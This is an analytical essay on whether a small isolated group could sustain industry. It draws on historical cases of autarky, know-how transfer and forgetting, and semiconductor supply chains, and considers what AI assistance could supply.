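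The numbers in the last column are rough. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare add economies of scale, Hungary's loss rises to between 76% and 91%, while Russia implausibly ends up slightly better off without trade. The versions with many industries also assume that buyers spend a fixed share of their income on each industry's goods, whatever the price. If a country can't make one of those goods, the calculated loss is total. The formula is therefore least reliable for goods a country doesn't know how to make, which matter most for self-sufficiency.

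### Russia since 2022, and North Korea

Western governments restricted sales of machine tools and electronics to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China did not join them, so Russia is far from cut off from trade. It is still a useful case because it is a large industrial country with many engineers and a strong motive to replace the lost imports.

Russian officials report success in some industries. In *Russia Now 80% Self-Sufficient in Oil and Gas Equipment* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik, the industry minister says that the domestic share of oil and gas equipment rose from around 43% to nearly 80% in a little over ten years. The minister has an obvious interest in reporting a high number. Even if the figure is right, the remaining fifth could include the hardest parts to make.

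Russian companies are less optimistic about equipment in general. *Исключение электроники* (Цейко, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports a survey by Russia's main industrial lobby in which 52% of firms had found no replacement for their foreign equipment. Aviation and energy had notable shortages.

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, are especially important because factories need them to make other machines. Russia spent some 340–350 billion roubles on machine tools and tooling in 2025, and 75–80% of the money went abroad, according to an interview with two industry leaders in the government's newspaper (Тихонова, 2026, *Инструмент независимости*). Russian factories made 11,247 metalworking machines that year, down from 11,361 in 2024. This was the first fall in seven years, even though sanctions should have reduced foreign competition.

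Russian arms factories have kept their Western machines running. Yurchenko (2026, *Investigation*) used leaked documents to identify more than 50 Russian defence companies that operate precision machinery from Germany, Switzerland and Sweden. A Russian service firm with Swiss links maintained the machines during the war and helped the factories find Western spare parts.

The computer that steers a machine tool's cutting head seems harder to replace than the machine's frame. Siemens of Germany and Fanuc of Japan make widely used ones. ZN.ua's *Верстати для «Іскандерів». Чому обладнання Siemens і Fanuc досі постачається в РФ* describes a Russian distributor that sells equipment with Western control systems to arms makers, using invented brand names. ZN.ua's *Росія готує заміну Siemens і Fanuc на власних підприємствах ВПК* reports that Russia also copies Western machine tools and develops its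 own control systems, but that its firms still prefer Fanuc's.

Chinese machines have filled part of the gap. In October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russian missile makers were using more of them, according to BlackSeaNews' *ГУР*. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve*, based on four years of Moscow trade fairs, found that Chinese suppliers were themselves bringing in Western technology. These last few reports come from Ukrainian outlets, which have reason to argue for tighter sanctions, but the Russian figures on machine-tool spending support the same conclusion and come from sources without that motive.

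North Korea has been isolated for much longer, but its government publishes few statistics, so any account of its industry is patchy. It has little oil and little land for cotton, so it built a textile industry around vinalon, a stiff synthetic fibre made from coal and limestone using a great deal of electricity. Its farms and fertiliser plants came to rely on cheap fuel from the Soviet bloc. When those supplies dried up in the early 1990s, harvests fell and a severe famine followed. North Korea has since built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but investigators have found foreign electronics in the wreckage of its missiles.

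In all four countries, producers could usually replace old and simple goods if they accepted higher costs or lower quality. For goods near the technological frontier, the countries usually smuggled them, settled for something worse or did without. The age of a technology seems to matter as well as its difficulty. A nuclear weapon is very hard to build, but the basic methods date from the 1940s, and a government that wants one badly enough will spend almost any amount to get it. Control electronics keep improving, so a country that copies today's model may be behind again by the time its factory opens. China's chip programme faces the same problem.

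### Was bad government to blame?

North Korea is a weak test of isolation, because central planning and repression would probably have kept it poor even with open borders. South Korea traded with the world and grew rich, but it also had a very different economic system, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference came from trade.

Japan is a better test. Bernhofen and Brown cite historians who find that competitive markets set most prices and wages in Japan late in the Tokugawa clan's rule. Workers could move between jobs, and farmers switched crops in response to demand. Yet Japanese cotton and iron techniques were still far behind Europe's, so a working market economy was evidently not enough to keep up. But Japan might have lagged even with open ports, since many countries that did trade in 1850 hadn't adopted modern spinning or ironmaking either.

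Policy explains part of Russia's trouble. Georgy Samodurov, head of the Russian machine-tool association, blames the fall in output on the central bank, saying its monetary policy has made it nearly impossible for customers to invest. Even firms that work on state orders are slow to switch to Russian tools, because their internal standards specify imported ones. Better policy might get more Russian machines built. But policy alone doesn't explain why buyers who can get a Fanuc controller still choose it over a Russian one, despite some legal risk and expense.

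### From countries to a small group

Japan had around 30 million people in the 1850s, about 30,000 times as many as a group of 1,000. If Hungary would lose far more than the United States from autarky, a group of 1,000 should lose even more, but the formula can't show how much. Suppose the group buys 99% of what it uses from outside, so λ is 0.01. With ε at 5, the simple formula gives a loss of about 60%. A loss of that size would be painful but survivable, but the estimate is surely too low because the formula assumes that the group could make some version of everything it now buys.

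A percentage of GDP is also the wrong measure for a small group. Much of the American loss in 1808 came from higher prices for sugar, coffee and tea, which an industrial project could do without. A missing bearing might stop the group's only mill while adding almost nothing to an estimate of national losses.

These countries also had to feed and employ their whole populations. Bernhofen and Brown assume that about 85% of Japan's workers were in farming. After Japan opened to trade, imported cloth and yarn pushed up to a fifth of the mostly rural workforce out of cotton textiles, so making cloth by hand had taken a great deal of labour. A group of 1,000 needs much less food and cloth, and could stockpile years' worth of both. But it doesn't have millions of workers who could switch to making whatever is scarce, so its machines would have to do that work.

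None of these countries had capable AI when it was first cut off. Some Japanese knew about Western inventions but couldn't put them to use, and AI that can guide people through unfamiliar work might have changed that. Russia could have used advanced AI in the past year or so, but it is too early to expect much effect on its machine tools. Marat Manaev, who runs a Russian toolmaking firm, says investors in the industry have to plan five to ten years ahead.

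Smuggling might be easier for a small group than for Russia, because the group would need a few crates of controllers and bearings instead of enough for thousands of factories. But smuggling works only while somebody abroad still makes the parts. If the rest of the industrial economy were gone, the group would have no equivalent of the Swiss and German suppliers whose parts Russia's arms plants could still get.

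## The history of moving, copying and losing know-how

Japan made almost no use of Western technology in the 1850s, but by 1910 its modern textile mills got nearly as much output from each unit of capital as Britain's did. Know-how can evidently move between countries within a lifetime. It can travel in books, in machines or in people, and an AI system can replace a library much more easily than it can replace a foreman who has run the same furnace for 20 years. So it matters which of the three contributed most to past transfers.

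### How Japan translated the Industrial Revolution

The best evidence that books matter comes from Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein's *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025). They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages, counting works on industry, technology, commerce and agriculture. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic and not many more in Japanese.

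When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese had no words for the steam engine or the telegraph. The government then set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English–Japanese dictionaries. Translators made new words out of Chinese characters, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for the telegraph. The government went on to pay for translations on a large scale, and at least 74% of the translators whose careers can be traced worked for it. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, which was more than any language except English and French had in 1870.

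Japan's exports changed at about the same time. Manufactures stayed at around a quarter of exports from 1868 to 1883, and then their share more than doubled by 1896.

Many other things were changing in Japan in those years, so Juhász and colleagues also compared industries. If written know-how mattered, the industries with the most to learn from British inventions should have gained the most. To measure how much each industry had to learn, they collected 460 English technical books, such as guides to running a cotton mill, and summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned both into lists of word frequencies, gave less weight to words that appear everywhere, and calculated how similar the lists were:

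BPR = (B · T) ÷ (|B| × |T|)

Here B is the list for the patents, T is the list for one industry's manuals, and BPR stands for "British patent relevance". BPR is 0 if the two lists share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. The measure does not depend on which books the Japanese translated, which is an advantage because the government may have favoured industries that were going to grow anyway.

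The researchers then collected trade data for 93 industries in 37 countries and colonies from 1880 to 1910. In Japan, when an industry scored one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. Elsewhere the relationship was slightly negative on average. The effect in Japan is very large, but it explains only about 11% of the variation in export growth among 71 industries there.

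Other countries with plenty of technical books show the same pattern only faintly, though they should share it if books made the difference. In places that spoke one of the four main technical languages, the effect was 7.8 points higher than in the rest of the world outside Japan, but the effect in that comparison group was −7.0, so the net effect was less than one point. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it started late and had more to learn. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from one country.

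The timing helps rule out some other explanations. By 1875 Japan had been open to trade for more than 15 years, and its new government had carried out most of the main reforms. Yet between 1875 and 1880 the industries with the most to learn from Britain grew more slowly than others, as they did in much of the rest of Asia. The pattern had reversed by the mid-1890s, after the surge in translation. The result also holds without textiles, or after adjusting for how much steam power each industry used.

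The effect of books is harder to separate from that of teachers. A purchasing agent for the old government had advised bringing home a foreign instructor, "a live machine," with each machine bought. Japan hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training. It also sent students abroad and founded an engineering college with long placements in mines and companies. Most of this began in the early 1870s, well before exports changed. But people who trained as engineers in the 1870s would have been running factories by the late 1880s, when the translations were accumulating. School attendance among boys also rose from 40% in 1874 to 91% in 1890, which meant that far more workers could read the books.

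China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies and conclude that written know-how may be necessary for industrial growth but is not enough.

Some information is also hard to convey in words. In *Spinning the Web*, Juhász and Steinwender (2018) found that after the telegraph arrived, trade in intermediate cotton goods such as yarn grew more than trade in finished goods, because a merchant could specify yarn in a telegram but often had to see a sample of a finished product. An AI adviser with a camera would receive much more information than a telegraph could carry, but it would still depend on someone to point the camera at the right thing.

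### Machines with and without training

Two aid programmes in the 1950s were close to experiments on how much machines help without training. In Italy, the United States paid for managers of small and medium-sized firms to visit American factories, and offered cheap loans for American machines. Firms could apply for either or both. After they had applied, the US government unexpectedly cut the budget, and only firms in five provinces took part. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares them with firms elsewhere that had applied for the same help but did not receive it.

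Giorcelli reports in Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run* that firms whose managers made the trip became 15% more productive within a year and 49% more productive over 15 years. After 15 years, 90% of these firms were still in business, against 68% of the comparison firms. Firms that received only machines improved gradually for about ten years before their gains levelled off. Firms that had both the trip and the machines gained more than the two separate effects added together.

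The managers brought home fairly simple methods. They began to maintain machines regularly, keep track of orders and train their workers. Other Italian firms could in principle have copied them, but few did. Giorcelli suggests that these firms may not have known about the methods or may have doubted that they would be profitable. Few managers spread the methods by changing jobs, since 88% of those who had visited America were still at the same firm 15 years later.

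The Chinese case involved much heavier industry. The Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of whole Soviet factories, including 304 steel plants. Each was to receive machines, blueprints and about three years of training from visiting experts. Fires at Soviet factories, railway accidents and interpreters who were slow to learn Chinese caused delays. In July 1960, after the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 of the steel plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and were running on old Chinese equipment.

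Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed these plants for four decades. For the first two years, plants with only the new machines made no more steel than plants with neither. After seven years they made 12% more, and after 20 years the advantage had disappeared. Plants that had also received training did much better:

| Years after the Soviet transfer | Extra steel from training, compared with machines only |
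|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 40 | 49% |

The trained plants did this with about the same number of workers. Soviet experts had taught their workers to check the chemistry of molten metal in two minutes instead of 50, so they could correct a batch before it was finished. The trained plants also did more preventive maintenance and had fewer breakdowns. At Tangshan, which had a Soviet furnace but no trainers, an American visitor in the early 1960s saw workers copying Soviet products without understanding them and scrapping enormous amounts of steel.

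The most relevant result for a group without trade comes from the period when the Soviet machines became obsolete and China was largely closed to foreign technology. Plants that had received training developed a newer steelmaking process that uses oxygen, and adopted continuous casting, which turns molten metal directly into slabs. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to do either than plants that had received no Soviet help. Training therefore helped people replace their equipment as well as run it.

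The output figures come from a planned economy whose managers had reasons to exaggerate, although Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that other firms could check, and measured output in tonnes. They also found no sign that better plants got trainers first. But none of the 304 plants received training without machines, so the study can't show what the experts would have achieved with old equipment. It also can't separate the effect of the experts' lectures from that of their demonstrations beside the furnace.

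### Copying a bomber, a laser, a lost material and a jet engine

Some imitators had no willing teacher, only a sample of the product, a description of it or a few old records. Four cases show how much these helped. They aren't representative, since historians and auditors tend to write about dramatic successes and expensive failures.

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber was a copy of the American B-29. In 1944 several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin kept them. He told the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft instead of finishing his own design. Engineers took one apart, and according to CBS News they measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. Thousands of people at 900 factories and research institutes worked on the project for 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

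The copy first flew on 19 May 1947, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* reports that more than 270 were in service by 1950. Materials seem to have caused most of the difficulty. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that didn't match American sheet, so engineers had to work out which thickness to use for each part. The Warfare History Network adds that they also found unfamiliar alloys in the aircraft and had to start producing them.

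The Soviet Union did this very quickly, but it already built large aircraft, and its engine makers had been producing and improving American designs under licence since the 1930s. Its engineers learned what to make from the sample and relied on this existing industry to make it.

**The TEA laser.** The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was far simpler than a bomber, and physicists had published descriptions of it. Even so, Collins found that no laboratory got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Talking to a well-informed intermediary who hadn't was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with good contacts.

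One detail builders missed was that certain wires had to be very short. People with a working laser didn't always know this mattered, so they didn't mention it. Collins later described a similar case in which Western physicists took about 20 years to match Russian measurements of how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating, a delay he blamed partly on missing tacit knowledge. Both studies cover a handful of research teams working at the edge of what anyone could do, so they may exaggerate how often this happens with established technology.

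**Fogbank** is the code name of a material that the United States uses in some nuclear warheads. In 2000 the agency responsible decided to make more of it, about a decade after production had ended. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left. The agency had to build a new facility and spend an extra $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was about a year late.

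Even after the staff reconstructed the old process, the product was not consistently right. An account from Los Alamos National Laboratory traces the problem to a difference in a purchased ingredient. The original makers had succeeded partly by luck. They never realised that the difference mattered, so better records would not have solved the problem.

**Chinese jet engines.** For decades, China has had Russian fighter engines to examine. It began developing a comparable engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s, but the engine entered service only around 2010 and was unreliable at first. China's J-20 stealth fighter still used Russian engines when it entered service in 2017, and Chinese ones replaced them a few years later. The state company that now makes China's aircraft engines had about 96,000 employees when the government set it up in 2016.

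The turbine blades are among the most difficult parts. They spin in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so each must be cast as a single crystal with fine cooling channels inside. An engineer can work out a finished blade's shape and composition by examining it, but not how the maker controlled the furnace. Engineers must also run whole engines for thousands of hours to find out what wears out.

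In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli discuss this case and argue that weapons have become so complex that imitators now gain much less from copying or spying than they used to. Before the First World War, for example, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China has since replaced the Russian engines in its front-line fighters, but catching up took more than 30 years and the resources of a very large state.

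### How fast know-how fades

A group that acquired the know-how it needed would also have to keep it. Economists have tried to measure how quickly firms lose know-how, mostly by tracking how much labour each unit takes. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the L-1011 airliner, of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Workers improved with practice, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first, but later planes began to need more labour again.

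Benkard explained the reversal by treating experience as a stock that wears away:

E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + planes built last month

E is experience, measured in planes. Benkard's model fitted the data best when 4% of this experience disappeared each month, which leaves 61% after a year without production. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience cuts the labour per plane by 35–40%. After a year's break, the firm would therefore still know how to build the plane, but would need around 35–45% more labour for each one.

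Part of the loss probably came from an unusual labour contract. When Lockheed laid people off, senior workers could take over the jobs of junior ones, so a single change could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Experience was also partly specific to each version of the plane. One later version had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience from building one version carried over to the other.

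Other economists think forgetting had little to do with it. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by Morris Kleiner and two former economists at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. They had detailed data on that company's MD-80 and found that strikes and parts shortages explained most of its cost increases. When they applied the same approach to the L-1011, they found a smaller role for forgetting, but they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages because Lockheed's data weren't available. If they are right, some of what looks like lost skill was trouble with suppliers.

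Estimates for American shipyards in the Second World War vary even more. Hidalgo, whom kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, says that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated a monthly loss of 15–25% in 1990, and that Peter Thompson later lowered it to 3–6%. In the abstract of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) goes further and says the true rate may be zero. The differences add up quickly over a year:

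| Industry and estimate | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, 1990 estimate | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| L-1011 airliners | 4% | 61% |
| Shipyards, later estimate | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Shipyards, lowest estimate | 0% | 100% |

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) had already found that output per worker at one large yard rose largely because the yard added equipment and let quality fall, with more ships developing dangerous cracks. If so, the shipbuilders had learned less than the rise in output suggests, and had less know-how to forget.

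All these firms kept operating with some of their experienced staff, so the estimates are of little use for predicting what happens when a plant closes and loses everyone, as with Fogbank. People also lose skills they don't use. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the effects of staff leaving from those of fading skills at ambulance companies, and found that fading skills accounted for a sizeable part of the forgetting. A small group would have to worry about this for rare jobs, such as relining a furnace, because it might have only one or two people who had ever done them.

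### Do small populations lose their tools?

Anthropologists have made a related but more disputed claim that a small, isolated population gradually loses complex technology even if nobody makes a mistake in running it. The main example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived it had perhaps 4,000 people with one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten a lot of fish, but by then the Tasmanians had stopped doing both.

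In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation. In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population gets more chances at a lucky improvement. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. (The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the probability distribution that Henrich assumed.) Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). For a craft with α/β = 7, that takes about 600 people. For a harder one with α/β = 9 it takes about 4,500. Below that number the craft deteriorates until only a simpler version is left.

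Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by comparing fishing tools from ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Larger populations tended to have more kinds, as the theory predicts, but the data fit only loosely. The Trobriand Islands had around 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

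Critics doubt both the model and the evidence. Dwight Read argued that Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Mark Collard and others found that environmental risk predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and two colleagues argued that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn, for example that everyone can identify and copy the best craftsman. Ten islands are also a very small sample. Population size plausibly matters, but these models aren't reliable enough to calculate the minimum size of an industrial society.

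The model helps show what AI would change. An AI system can be copied exactly, so α is zero and the know-how it holds would not deteriorate, however small the group was. But exact copies don't vary, so β is also zero and copying alone would never produce an improvement. The group would have to find improvements by running experiments. Skills that people still needed to have themselves would depend on people learning from each other, or on how well an AI could teach them.

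### What AI could have supplied

An AI system with today's written knowledge could have saved many of these imitators a lot of work. The table gives a rough judgement for each case, based on an AI that is a very good engineer but has no equipment of its own.

| Case | What AI could plausibly have known or worked out | What they would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese industry | Translations, engineering courses, answers to workers' questions | Imported machines and practice in running them |
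| Chinese steel | Quality checks, maintenance plans, causes of flawed batches | People to take samples and repair furnaces |
| Tu-4 | Drawings, changes of thickness, substitute alloys | Rolling mills, engine works and many other factories |
| TEA laser | The reason the wires had to be short | Someone to build and adjust it |
| Fogbank | Which differences from the old process to investigate first | A plant in which to make and test trial batches |
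| Jet engines | Blade designs, likely causes of casting faults | Furnaces, skilled casters and long endurance tests |

Translation is the clearest gain from AI. When the adviser behind Japan's first cotton mill needed an English book on spinning, a translator took a year to put it into Dutch, which the adviser could read. An AI system could translate the book in minutes and explain the difficult parts. A small group would therefore start with technical literature in its own language, which Japan's government took several decades to build up.

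An AI could later work out some knowledge that was once tacit. Long wires slow the burst of current that a TEA laser needs, and anyone who knows circuit theory can see why that is a problem once they think to look. An AI might have listed the wires as a possible fault, but probably alongside dozens of others. The laboratory would still have had to test them, though it might have finished in weeks instead of months. Fogbank was harder because nobody had ever known that one of its ingredients mattered. An AI could have compared the old and new materials and suggested which differences to investigate, but only trial batches could have confirmed the answer.

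The Chinese steel plants are the most important case because training made such a large difference there. Much of what the Soviet experts taught was classroom material, such as chemistry, statistics, production planning and quality control. An AI could teach all of this at every workstation and at any hour, whereas the interpreters alone delayed the Soviet experts by months. If this teaching produced most of the 49% gain, AI could deliver most of that gain too. But the experts may have been useful mainly because they stood next to the furnace for three years and could see, hear and correct what people were doing. The steel data can't show which explanation is right. Trials in which AI guides people through unfamiliar hands-on work are a more direct test.

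AI would have done least to reduce the number of other factories needed. Better software might have cut the thousands of people who measured and drew the B-29's parts to a few dozen, but factories would still have had to roll the aluminium. The Chinese steel plants drew on more than 2,200 suppliers, which the government had set up to keep materials arriving on time. A group that took over one of those plants and ran it as well as any Soviet expert would still have needed most of what those suppliers made.

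## Advanced chips as the hardest case

ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing patterns onto chips, has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. That is more than twice as many suppliers as the Chinese steel plants had, and a chip factory, or "fab", needs many other kinds of machines too.

A group that relies on AI needs chips to run both its robots and the AI that does its engineering, so a shortage would slow every other project at once. No country makes the most advanced chips alone. Taiwan makes most of them, using Dutch and American machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software.

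A shortage of cheap chips can also hold up large projects. Dan Kim was chief economist of the US government office that subsidised new fabs under the CHIPS Act. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim recalls hearing from executives during the pandemic that billion-dollar cruise ships were unfinished because they lacked $2,000 worth of simple chips.

### From quartz to accelerator

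An AI accelerator is a package of chips built to do the calculations that AI systems need. Its supply chain starts with quartz. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to make silicon that is about 99% pure. Chemical plants convert this silicon into a liquid, distil it and turn it back into solid silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. About five companies make silicon this pure, and the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* places the critical plants in the United States, Germany and Japan.

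Wafer makers melt the silicon, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a single crystal as wide as a dinner plate. They saw it into wafers and polish them. Five companies make most of the world's wafers. The crucible slowly dissolves into the molten silicon, so the crucible has to be made of exceptionally pure quartz. Two companies mine most of that quartz around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

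Chipmakers transfer the circuit pattern to the wafer using masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for the most advanced masks, and two other companies, one in Austria and one in Japan, make most of the machines that write patterns on them.

Inside the fab, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and etching machines cut the pattern into the film. The fab repeats this cycle for every layer. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most of the deposition and etching machines. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel run fabs at or near the frontier.

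An advanced wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps over about three months, and as in the O-ring model, a small failure rate at each step would ruin most of the chips. The long production time also limits how fast anyone can learn. An AI system could plan hundreds of experiments to run in parallel on different wafers, but when each experiment depends on the result of the last, a fab can complete only about four full rounds a year. Engineers can go faster by testing a short part of the process separately, though this won't reveal every fault that appears in a finished chip.

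Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the memory next to the processor on a base with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC does most of this work for the leading accelerators, and a few specialist firms do the rest.

The table gives an example of a recent plant for most of these stages, using the companies' own announcements.

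| Stage | Main suppliers | Example and approximate cost | Time from groundbreaking to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure silicon | About 5 | Wacker, Tennessee: $2.5 billion | 5 years |
| Wafers | 5 | GlobalWafers, Texas: $3.5 billion | 2½ years |
| Advanced processors | 3 | TSMC, Arizona: $20 billion per fab | 3½ years |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix, South Korea: $15 billion | 2 years |
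| Advanced packaging | A handful | Amkor, Arizona: $7 billion | A little over 2 years (planned) |

One plant of each kind would cost about $48 billion. That excludes mask-making, for which companies rarely publish separate figures, and the factories that make the machines, which are harder to reproduce than the fabs.

### The machine only one company makes

The size of the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

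finest line = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm). The best of them put water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion, to reach an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nm wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. Although their NA is only 0.33, their finest line is about 12 nm. (Names such as "7 nm" are labels for generations of chip technology and no longer describe the size of any part.)

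A fab can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times using shifted masks. This method, called multipatterning, takes longer and creates more chances for error.

Generating and steering EUV light is extremely difficult. ASML's machines hit drops of molten tin with lasers 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 °C. Ordinary lenses absorb the light, so the German company Zeiss makes mirrors for it. Each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, according to Winston's newsletter, Frontier. A single layer would reflect only about 1% of the light.

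The number of parts in a machine is a poor guide to how hard it is to copy. The EUV machine has around 100,000 parts, according to *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, a blog post by the software vendor Lightsource. Soviet engineers counted roughly as many in the B-29, which they copied in about three years. But Soviet factories could learn to make most of the B-29's parts, whereas only Zeiss has made production mirrors for EUV.

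A standard EUV machine costs €170–200 million and the newest type, High-NA, about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. In 2025, ASML sold 44 standard machines and four High-NA ones, and spent €4.7 billion on research and development (ASML, *Financial performance*). Development took a long time even with willing partners. A small team at ASML began work on a prototype in 2001, shipped two prototypes to research centres in 2006 and saw the first full test chips in 2008, according to the company's *Making EUV*. Commercial chips followed only in 2019.

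### What independence would cost a country

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that giving every major region its own complete chip supply chain would require at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The estimate predates the boom in AI chips, and the industry had an interest in making independence look expensive because it wanted to keep selling abroad.

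Kim gives a much larger but very informal number. When officials asked whether the CHIPS Act's $39 billion could end US dependence on China and Taiwan for chips, Kim said it could not, adding, "if you gave me $3 trillion, maybe". Kim puts the chip industry's worldwide investment at $150 billion a year, so $3 trillion would equal 20 years of it.

Both numbers are for supplying a large economy with every kind of chip it buys, at a tolerable price. A small group needs far less, so it would spend less. But working out how to make an EUV mirror costs nearly the same whether the group needs six or 600.

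### Moving a fab with the owner's help

TSMC's Arizona fabs test how well a willing company can move its chipmaking know-how to another country. TSMC could use its own building designs, buy the same machines it uses in Taiwan and send its own staff. The US government is putting in nearly $12 billion, according to the World Economic Forum article.

TSMC broke ground in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. It sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install the machines, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The fab started production in late 2024. Kim says it had a rough start but now makes 4 nm chips with a competitive yield (the share of chips that work).

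The World Economic Forum article is more pessimistic, arguing that a company can't transfer its production experience along with a factory. It notes that the Arizona site will be a generation behind Taiwan even when all its fabs are running. Arizona's good yields are evidence against the argument about experience, at least for a process TSMC had already mastered. The lag is also partly deliberate, because Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its newest technology at home.

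TSMC had more trouble moving its suppliers. Kim's office expected them to follow the big fabs to the United States, but Taiwanese suppliers told Kim to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. TSMC moved the know-how for one stage of the chain in three or four years by moving people, but much of the chain behind that stage stayed where it was. A small group would have even less chance of attracting suppliers, because it would buy so little.

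### China's attempt

China is trying to build the whole chain without the cooperation of the companies that lead it. A 2006 national plan aimed at technological independence, and the effort has grown much larger since. The World Economic Forum article puts the spending at $150 billion, some of it on copying ASML's lithography. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine there.

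Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic firms in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The domestic share was above 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measuring equipment and only 18% for lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips and packaging. China is therefore catching up quickly in machines that several companies make, but much more slowly in lithography, which ASML dominates.

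**Older lithography.** In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion DUV machines. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project had forecast a month earlier that China would not reach commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

The news makes that forecast look pessimistic but doesn't refute it. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 a year. The first ones will go to fabs for testing. Nobody has published their speed or accuracy. A similar machine that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, began testing in 2025 resembled an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries of those parts limited production to five.

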